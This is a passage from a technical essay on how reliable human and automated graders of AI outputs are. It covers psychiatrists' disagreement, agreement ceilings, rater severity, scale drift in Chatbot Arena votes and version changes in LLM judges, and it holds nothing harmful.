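Jafari and colleagues interpret the −0.203 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If they mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders, that is inconsistent with the ICC. The ICC's numerator is the average covariance between graders, and the ICC was positive (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123), so the psychiatrists' grades tended weakly to rise and fall together.

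This is mostly because C graded severely. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. The paper notes that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A rated 4, but C also gave a 2 to 89% of the others.

The ICC of 0.087 includes that severity as error, which makes the ceiling on a correlation look too low. The three psychiatrists' average grades for boundaries have a variance of 0.82. Based on the published counts, the variance within A's grades was about 0.5 and within C's about 0.2. If B's was between 0.25 (the minimum for whole-number grades averaging 3.54) and 1, severity accounts for roughly 60% to 70% of the total variance on this factor, compared with about 2% among the HealthBench physicians. Excluding severity raises the ICC to between 0.2 and 0.3. This raises the ceiling on an automated grader's correlation with the average of the three psychiatrists' grades from 0.47 to between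 0.65 and 0.75, close to the ceiling for the factors with higher ICCs.

### Is it measurement error?

A gap of 1.69 points over 360 responses can't be chance, and C described a rule that would produce it. Much of the disagreement on boundaries is therefore clearly systematic. On active listening, the three averages lie within 0.4 points of one another, so severity explains little, yet the ICC was only 0.295. The remaining disagreement could be stable differences of opinion or within-grader noise. Nobody graded a response twice, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from assessing how consistent each psychiatrist was. They therefore can't rule out measurement error on most of the factors.

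*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) includes a small check of this kind, giving its annotators five questions twice. Its five annotators also differed in severity on one criterion, marking between 1 and 13 of 30 outputs "Below Target". The paper attributes this to different readings of the rubric.

The psychiatrists' rubric may have caused some of their disagreement too. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer and A a 4 for the referral, even if their clinical views were identical. Asking about the disclaimer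 and the referral separately would show how much of the gap remains.

The harm grades also fit the interpretation poorly. Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores on the harm factors mean more harm, and conclude that C saw the responses as both the most harmful and the least adequate. But in the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used that rubric, C considered the responses safer than the other two did, while grading them lowest on most other factors. That view may be coherent, but the paper describes a different one. A single severity correction for C would then also make C's harm grades worse.

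Psychiatrist B's grades for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, while Psychiatrist A's correlated at 0.40. B may see the two qualities as closely connected, or may have formed one overall impression that influenced both grades. Psychologists call this second possibility a *halo effect* and usually count it as measurement error. A halo effect would recur if B graded the same responses again, so a second round of grading wouldn't distinguish it from a clinical view that the two qualities are connected.

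The ICCs may also be low partly because the responses were similar in quality. All four models usually gave acceptable answers, and the average harm grades were between 3.9 and 4.8.

Three people are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists sometimes disagree this much, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as an existence proof. It can't show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, particularly because the researchers chose these three for their different specialties, orientations and patients. It also can't separate the effect of a framework from the effect of the person using it, since each framework has only one representative. A and B even listed the same theoretical orientation.

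The interviews came after the grading, and the researchers used them to explain patterns they had already found. A stronger test would have a larger group of psychiatrists state their frameworks before grading, as the paper recommends, and then compare agreement within and between frameworks.

The existing data allow a smaller test. C gave 28 responses a boundaries grade other than 2, and those grades averaged about 3.6. If C followed the stated rule, these should be the responses that mention being an AI. If they are, an automated grader could easily learn C's standard, no matter how little C agrees with A.

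### What the average of incompatible grades measures

When A gives a response a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a response that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the response that way. Averaging also gives the psychiatrists unequal influence on the ranking. C's grades hardly vary, so they lower most responses' averages without changing the order, which depends almost entirely on A's and B's grades.

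How well an automated grader could match these averages depends on whether the psychiatrists' differences are stable. In the table below, grades have a total variance of 1 after severity is removed, and any two psychiatrists correlate at 0.30, about the best figure in the study. Most of the disagreement in the left column comes from each psychiatrist's own standard, while all of it in the right column is noise. The ceilings are for an automated grader that has learned whatever is stable in the grades.

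| | Own standards | Only noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance shared by all psychiatrists | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Variance from each psychiatrist's own standard | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ceiling against one psychiatrist | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling against the average of these three | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The square-root rule gives 0.55 and 0.75 in both columns. If Jafari and colleagues are right about the frameworks, those figures are too low for an automated grader meant to reproduce these particular psychiatrists' grades, but not for one meant to represent psychiatrists in general.

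In the left column, an automated grader that copied A's standard perfectly would correlate at 0.89 with A's grades, 0.71 with the average of the three, and only 0.34 with C's. A developer who saw only the last two figures would think the grader needed improvement. If the frameworks really conflict, the developer has to choose which one the product should follow, or report a separate ceiling for each.

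### Expert panels that agreed more

The ten domain experts in *RECITE* agreed much better, with a QWK between 0.53 and 0.82. Their task was narrower. They rated, from 0 to 4, how closely a model's revised eligibility criteria for a clinical trial matched the criteria the trial adopted, so they had something close to an answer key. The benchmark's models also varied widely, with average automated scores from 0.2 to 3.0. If the sample the experts graded was similarly varied, that would have raised their agreement too.

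*RECITE* concludes that its automated grader, with a QWK of 0.69, is not measurably worse than a representative human, because that figure lies within the experts' range. But a QWK of 0.54 would also have passed that test, and the range tends to widen as a study includes more pairs of experts. If one expert's grade has a reliability of 0.68, near the middle of the range, the ceiling against a single grade is about 0.82, so the automated grader still has room to improve.

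The experts gave 200 ratings to 160 items, so their agreement with one another seems to have been measured on few shared items. The paper calls the experts' remaining subjectivity "irreducible", but doesn't report that any expert rated the same item twice.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, sixteen managers rated a model's decisions in ten business scenarios on four criteria. Their average grade was 4.58 out of 5, but the average correlation between two managers' rankings was only 0.158. When almost all grades are high, small differences in how two people choose between a 4 and a 5 can hide whatever agreement they have.

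Averaging the managers' grades recovers much of the ranking. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of sixteen such managers' grades has a reliability of about 0.75, which puts the ceiling at 0.87 and the human-like level at 0.34. The automated grader reached 0.715, so it did much better than a typical manager would and somewhat worse than a perfect grader would. These figures are rough because the 40 averages come from only ten scenarios. The automated grader's average score was 3.53, more than a point below the managers' average, a difference that the rank correlation doesn't measure.

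On actionability, the automated grader's correlation with the managers was only 0.53. The paper attributes this to near-maximum scores, but the managers' average score was slightly higher on adherence to constraints (4.66 against 4.61), where the correlation was 0.90. With ten scenarios, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.87, so chance may explain the difference between the criteria.

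High grades can also make agreement look excellent. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a model's descriptions of 28 legal issues. Their scores for generality matched 64% of the time and averaged 4.75 and 4.32. Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when most grades fall in one category, was 0.93. The annotators rarely differed by much, but this doesn't establish that they could tell better descriptions from worse ones, which a ceiling on correlation depends on.

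Expert grades that are unreliable for single responses can still support comparisons between models. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three people with psychiatric training grade ten responses to each of 1,000 conversations. The researchers averaged the grades for each model before comparing them with those of four automated graders. On guidance, the consistency ICC between each automated grader and the experts was 0.85 to 0.95. These values are compatible with the psychiatrists' ICCs below 0.30 because averaging over 1,000 conversations removes nearly all the noise in single grades.

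On safety, the same ICC was only 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may require expertise that language models lack. But the experts' average safety grades for the nine models ranged from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. With grades this close together, the models would have been harder to rank on safety even if the automated graders judged it as well as guidance.

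### Experts as the answer key

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, used expert grades to compare five ways of prompting an automated grader (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*). They tested each method on school essays, long biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric in one prompt, did best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automated graders.

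Nonexperts also graded answers in a small pilot. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with little biology training graded 48 biology answers. The automated grader came as close to the expert grades as these people did, and sometimes closer, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The pilot supports replacing nonexperts with an automated grader for such tasks, but three people per task are too few to establish how well nonexperts grade in general.

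Dev and colleagues treat the expert grades as ground truth, although they warn that human graders can make mistakes. Suppose the experts' average grade for an essay has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. Even a perfect automated grader would then have a mean absolute error of 0.4 points when compared with that average, or 8% of the range on a scale from 1 to 6. For the DNA task, only one of three biologists graded each record, so differences in their severity also add to the automated grader's measured error.

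The scale for harmful requests has a different problem. Three people had each judged whether a model went along with the request, and Dev and colleagues added up their verdicts to make a scale from 0 to 3. They treated a 1 or a 2 as partial compliance, but those scores only show that the three people disagreed, perhaps because the model partly complied or because one of them misread a clear refusal. To score well, an automated grader has to predict how the votes split.

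### Why discussion raises agreement

Developers often ask experts to discuss some examples before grading. This improves the grades if it corrects a misunderstanding, such as confusion over which end of a harm scale is safe. But discussion can also lead everyone to adopt the same wrong interpretation, perhaps that of the most senior person.

Suppose the real quality of the outputs has a variance of 1. Each of two experts has a personal reading of the rubric, unrelated to quality, which adds 0.5 to the variance of their scores, and noise adds another 0.5. The table shows what happens if discussion leads both experts to adopt one of these personal readings or the correct one.

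| | No discussion | Same wrong reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the experts | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Estimated ceiling against their average | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of one expert's grades with quality | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of their average with quality | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Agreement rises in both cases, and it rises more when the experts settle on the wrong reading. Their average score then measures quality less accurately than before they talked, because their personal readings no longer partly cancel out.

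Jafari and colleagues give a similar reason for limiting their psychiatrists' discussion to 90 minutes. They argue that longer discussion could replace independent judgement with group conformity, and that it can't reveal a correct answer where none exists. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But discussion or better wording could fix the problem of the rubric's combined descriptions.

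To find out how discussion has affected the experts' grading, a developer can divide them into two groups that discuss the rubric separately and then grade the same outputs. If agreement is high within each group but low between them, each group has probably developed its own conventions. If all the experts trained in the same tradition, both groups may still make the same mistake, so at least some of the experts should have trained in a different one.

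Grades are no longer independent once experts have discussed and reconciled them, so *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports how well its two annotators agreed before discussion. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether a model had corrected an error (kappa = 0.68).

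## When graders change how they use the scale

A discussion can change graders' standards in an afternoon. Standards can also change over months without anyone intending it, because graders tire, get used to better outputs, or are replaced. The ceiling formula assumes that an output has the same chance of receiving each grade on the last day as on the first. That assumption fails under *scale drift*, which is a change over time, caused by the graders, in the grade that the same output receives.

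### What each change does to agreement

Suppose a developer tunes an automated grader to human grades from January and tests it against human grades from June. The outputs are equally good in both months, and the automated grader hasn't changed. The human graders may have changed in several ways:

- They may have become stricter, so that all grades are lower.
- They may use a narrower range, for example by avoiding 1 and 5.
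- They may understand a criterion differently. If "helpful" used to mean thorough and now means brief, some outputs gain and others lose.
- Some of them may have left, and their replacements may be stricter, although no individual has changed.

If the average grade falls by d standard deviations and the spread stays the same, the correlation r is unaffected, but

QWK ≈ r × 2 / (2 + d²).

A fall of half a standard deviation therefore multiplies QWK by 2 / 2.25, or 0.89, and a fall of one standard deviation multiplies it by 0.67. The table compares examples of all four changes.

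| What changed by June | Factor for the correlation | Factor for QWK |
|---|---|---|
| All grades fall by half a standard deviation | 1 | 0.89 |
| The spread of grades halves | 1 | 0.80 |
| Graders read a criterion differently, and the new true scores correlate at 0.8 with the old ones | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Newcomers who are stricter by half a standard deviation grade a random half of the outputs | 0.97 | 0.94 |

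If the ceiling is 0.82, an automated grader that predicted January's true scores perfectly would still correlate at 0.82 with June's grades after the fall in the first row. Its QWK, however, would be about 0.73. The developer could restore the QWK by lowering every automated grade by the same amount. Rescaling the automated grades similarly corrects for a narrower range, although human graders lose some information when they use fewer categories. Neither correction helps if human graders now reward different qualities, because the ranking of the outputs has changed.

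Drift within one grading project can also make the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose true scores and errors both have a variance of 1, and all graders become stricter by 0.7 points halfway through. If both grades of each output come from the same half of the project, they share the shift, so it looks like a real difference between outputs. The two grades correlate at 0.53, which gives an estimated ceiling of 0.73 for correlation with a single grade. An automated grader without access to the grading dates can reach only 0.69. Collecting one grade from each half for every output would keep the shift out of the correlation and show it as a difference between the average grades of the two halves.

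### What the three-wave survey model gets wrong

The three-wave model treats all lasting change as change in the thing measured, which in a survey is a person's attitude. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.72, people's true scores in rounds 1 and 3 correlated at 0.69, so a survey researcher would conclude that some people had changed their minds.

Suppose the same figures come from three rounds of grades for a fixed set of chatbot answers. Under the model, they would mean that the answers had changed in quality, but the text is the same, so the graders' standard must have changed. An automated grader that had learned the first round's standard perfectly would correlate with the third round's grades at 0.69 × √0.72, or 0.59. A developer who took the square root of the reliability alone would expect 0.85.

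The model also doesn't detect a uniform change in severity. If every grader takes off half a point in round 2 and another half point in round 3, the correlations stay the same as long as few grades hit the bottom of the scale. The averages fall, but in an attitude survey a lower average could mean that people like the government less, or that they like it as much as before and answer more harshly. Regrading stored outputs removes this ambiguity, but attitude surveys have no such test.

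### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They vote that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over time. These were either dated versions that vendors publish as fixed or models with published weights.

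For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, about five months apart on average. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Preferences between the models were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9 points in the first few months, when there were few votes.

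Part of the rise came from new voters, who were harsher from their first vote by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. But individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month overall and by 2.30 points a month when judging the same pair. The last figure is based on only 11,642 votes. The site also identified voters by network address, which a household or an office may share, so some of these "individual voters" may be several people.

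Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations by estimating the trend again under stricter conditions:

| Votes or adjustment | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
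| Only changes between major updates to the website | 2.61 |
| Only changes between any updates to the website | 1.03 |

The check on answer length addresses the possibility that vendors ran the "unchanged" models with different settings. The trend stays positive throughout, but its size is uncertain.

Harder prompts are the most difficult rival explanation to rule out. Voters write their own prompts, and someone who has used chatbots for months may ask harder questions. A rise within the same voter would then not show that the voter's standard had changed. The voting records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues relied on features such as the language, whether the prompt involved code, and seven difficulty tags. Adjusting for the prompt and the conversation lowered the trend only to 1.57, but these features explain just 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. They calculate that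 unrecorded features as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones could account for all of it if prompts as a whole explained 23% of that variation. Because that would require a great deal of unrecorded difficulty, a stricter standard is the better explanation, but only votes on identical prompts and answers could settle the question.

A developer can correct for most of the drift, without knowing its cause, by using votes on other models. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the rise was common to all the models. This doesn't help to identify the cause, since harder prompts would affect all the models too.

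A "both are bad" vote shows only that the better of two answers fell below the voter's threshold, not what grade either answer would get on an ordinal scale. If the perceived quality of the better answer follows a normal distribution, the rise in these votes from 15.5% to 23.3% in the fourteen pairs corresponds to a threshold about 0.29 standard deviations higher. If all grades on a 1-to-5 scale fell by that amount, QWK would be multiplied by 0.96. But the votes measure only one threshold, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 could have moved more, less or not at all.

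It is also unclear from the votes whether people adopted stricter standards or examined the answers more closely. Stricter standards would lower all grades by about the same amount, which a developer could correct for by subtracting the difference. Closer scrutiny might lower the grades of only those answers with hidden mistakes, which would change how the answers rank. This could have happened even though preferences between models stayed steady, because those preferences are averages over many answers.

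### When a stricter reviewer joins

A firm that monitors its own AI product may have only two or three reviewers, so one new reviewer can change the results. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three people scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They used a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays in the agent's replies and the structure of the conversation. The main score averages the share of items passed in each area, so it is closer to a continuous measure than to a grade from 1 to 5.

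Reviewer A scored interviews from every batch and worked alone until late May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. The third reviewer scored part of one batch. On interviews from the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months. After adjustment for the reviewers' severity, it rose by 0.102 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but a change in reviewers hid most of this improvement in the raw average. B, the stricter reviewer, graded none of the earlier batch and 43% of the later one, which lowered the later raw average by 0.34 (43% of the 0.79 difference in severity).

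The firm would need a separate correction for each area rather than one constant added to all of B's scores. B was stricter than A by 1.40 standard deviations on delays but by only 0.13 on conversation structure, and B reported critical failures less often than A did.

These corrections assume that each reviewer's severity stays constant. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap in severity between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would readily produce (p = 0.015). One reviewer's severity may have drifted. The gap could also have changed because the mix of faults in the agent's work changed, as B's strictness depended heavily on the kind of fault.

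The design can't detect a drift that both reviewers share. If A and B had become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between their scores would have stayed the same and the agent would have appeared to improve. A's scores, taken alone, also rose by 0.124 a month, but A could have become more lenient too. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they have to assume a stable standard.

Support tickets about interviews, which don't depend on the reviewers, fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This makes it less likely that growing leniency explains the whole improvement, although the mix of job applicants changed over the same months and could have affected both measures. A more direct test would have been for A to rescore some of the March recordings in August, mixed in with new ones.

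### Regrading reference outputs

A *reference output* is an unchanged output that people grade again in later rounds. Suppose a set of reference outputs averages 3.6 in January and 3.2 in June. If a new chatbot's answers average 3.5 in June, they would have averaged about 3.9 by January's standard.

The precision of the estimated shift depends on within-grader noise. If this noise has a variance of 0.4, regrading 50 outputs gives an estimate of one grader's shift with a standard error of 0.13 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of half a point but not one of a tenth.

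Reference outputs can also show a change in how graders read the criteria, if at least two people grade them in each round. Suppose two people's grades correlate at 0.50 when both grade in January or both grade in June, but at only 0.40 when one grades in January and the other in June. The true scores in the two months then correlate at 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. An automated grader that follows January's standard perfectly could reach a correlation of only 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.57, with a single June grade, where 0.71 is the square root of 0.50. This check needs several hundred reference outputs, because with 50 a difference between 0.50 and 0.40 could easily be chance.

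How the developer selects the reference outputs also matters. Testing organisations often choose equal numbers from each grade so that rare grades are present, but Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show by simulation that this can produce false alarms.

Suppose the outputs in a large pool average 4 and a single grade has a reliability of 0.50. If equal numbers of outputs graded 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are selected for regrading, their original grades average 3. Many of the low grades were too low by chance, so the new grades for those outputs will on average be halfway between the old ones and 4. The selection will now average about 3.5, and the graders will seem half a point more lenient even though their standards haven't changed.

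Choosing reference outputs at random, or in the same proportions as the original grades, avoids the problem. A developer who wants a balanced selection can instead make a separate comparison for each first grade. For outputs that first received a 2, for example, the developer compares the new grades with the second grades that other people gave such outputs in the original round. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, such tests gave false alarms about 2% of the time on average, regardless of how the responses were selected, and detected drift in more than three quarters of cases.

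The method assumes that graders don't recognise the reference outputs. If they do, they may repeat their old grades and hide the drift. It also assumes that the instructions and screen layout stay the same, and that the reference outputs resemble the new ones, because a shift measured on mediocre answers may not apply to excellent ones. As chatbots improve, old answers may collect at the bottom of the scale, where grades can't fall much further even if the graders keep getting stricter.

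Some testing programmes mix responses that experts have already scored into graders' work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how programmes use the results to retrain graders, rescore their work or dismiss them. These checks show whether graders still match the experts' recorded scores, but not whether the experts would give the same scores today.

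Drift can be too small to matter. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that graders of school essays became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. This is a scoring company's own summary of a published study, and school essays haven't improved rapidly in the way that may have raised expectations of chatbots.

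A developer also has to decide whether to remove the drift. If users now expect more from a chatbot, June's stricter grades describe their satisfaction better than corrected ones do. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of grades. For an agreement ceiling, the reliability estimate and the test need to use the same standard.

### Overlapping graders and changing severity

The interview study could separate the reviewers' effect on scores from the agent's because the reviewers scored interviews from the same batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two people and having at least one person grade in all the batches. Within a batch, the developer must also assign outputs without regard to their difficulty.

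Overlap between graders shows only how they change relative to one another. If each output is graded in only one month, the data can't show whether higher scores in June came from more lenient graders or better outputs.

When all the outputs are available from the start, the developer can solve this problem by giving each grader the outputs in a different random order. One person will then grade a given output on Monday and another on Thursday. If everyone grows stricter during the week, Thursday's grades will be lower than Monday's for the same outputs. When a product produces new outputs every month, the developer has to use reference outputs to compare grades across months.

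Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, builds changing severity into the many-facet Rasch model, which normally gives each grader one fixed severity. In the new model, a grader has a separate severity for each period t:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = 1.7 × (quality − severityₜ − thresholdₖ).

Pₖ is again the probability of grade k, and 1.7 is a scaling constant. In the model, severityₜ comes from a normal distribution centred on the grader's severity in the previous period. The standard deviation of that distribution, σ, measures how much the grader drifts, and is near zero for a steady grader.

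Uto had ten people grade 134 student essays over four days. Each person graded a quarter of the essays per day, in their own random order. Four of the ten drifted noticeably. One had severities of −0.58, −0.94, −0.56 and −0.36 on the four days, while one of the steady graders stayed between −0.68 and −0.72. To check the model, Uto told five more people to drift or misuse the scale. For a person told to become stricter every day, the estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

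Linking each period to the one before helps most when grades are scarce. In simulations where every grader scored every essay, it reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.24 to 0.17. With only two graders per essay, the error fell from 0.40 to 0.28.

With so few grades, however, the results depend heavily on how much the analyst initially assumes graders drift. If the analyst expects almost no drift, the model smooths away real changes, and if the analyst expects a lot, steady graders appear to fluctuate. Uto compared several assumptions by how well they fitted the data, but a developer with few grades may not be able to do this reliably.

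The model handles only some kinds of drift. It gives each grader their own thresholds, which correctly identified one grader told to use mainly 2, 3 and 4, and another told to use mainly 1, 3 and 5. But the thresholds don't vary over time, so the model can't represent a grader who starts with the full range and later narrows it. It also doesn't allow for a grader who reinterprets the criteria and then ranks the essays differently.

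The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds two effects that depend on the order of grading. A grader can become stricter or more lenient after an unusually good output. Graders can also become better at telling outputs apart as they warm up, and worse as they tire. This fatigue lowers the reliability of the grades, and therefore the ceiling, even if the average grade stays the same.

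Chen and colleagues found no sign in the Arena votes that people became harsher just after seeing a strong model. But the researchers knew only how strong the model was in general, not how good that particular answer was.

### New versions of automated graders

Automated graders drift too, usually in jumps. A vendor may release a new version or change the model behind an existing name. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version. All five pairs differed in severity by more than chance would explain:

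| Older and newer version | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Switching the grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would look like a sudden drop of 0.74 standard deviations in the quality of students' writing. The correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points stricter than the human graders, and Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points stricter. If the model and human scores are equally spread out, the formula for a shift in severity predicts a QWK of about 0.25 for Sonnet 4.6, so the shift alone can explain the fall.

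Zhang and Esposito's rule is that "a judge version is a rater," so a developer who changes versions should treat the new one as a new grader and have it score outputs that the old one has already scored. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

Comparing each version with human scores on 100 essays removed, on average, almost all of the apparent 133-point drop, although a single correction could still be off by about 13 points either way. The models' scores for individual essays still didn't match the human scores, and subtracting the constant offset reduced the typical error, averaged over the 12 models, only from 191 points to 160.

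A team that monitors a chatbot continuously has to work out whether a falling score comes from the chatbot or from the automated grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-graded outputs into the stream. The chatbot can't affect these outputs, so a change in the gap between their automated and human grades must come from the automated grader. The method raises one alarm when the chatbot's scores fall and another when this gap changes. If the gap alarm sounds first, or soon after the other, the method attributes the change to the automated grader.

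In Li's tests, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. When Li made the scoring prompt stricter, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. If the reference outputs appear too rarely, the alarm about the chatbot will sound well before the alarm about the automated grader.

Teams commonly run an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up, so this practice gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method instead accumulates evidence in a way that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the team checks.

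Because the human grades in Li's reference set never change, they can be used to detect a new version of the automated grader. But if people have become stricter since they gave those grades, an automated grader can match the reference set perfectly and still be too lenient by today's standard. People therefore also need to regrade some of the reference outputs from time to time.
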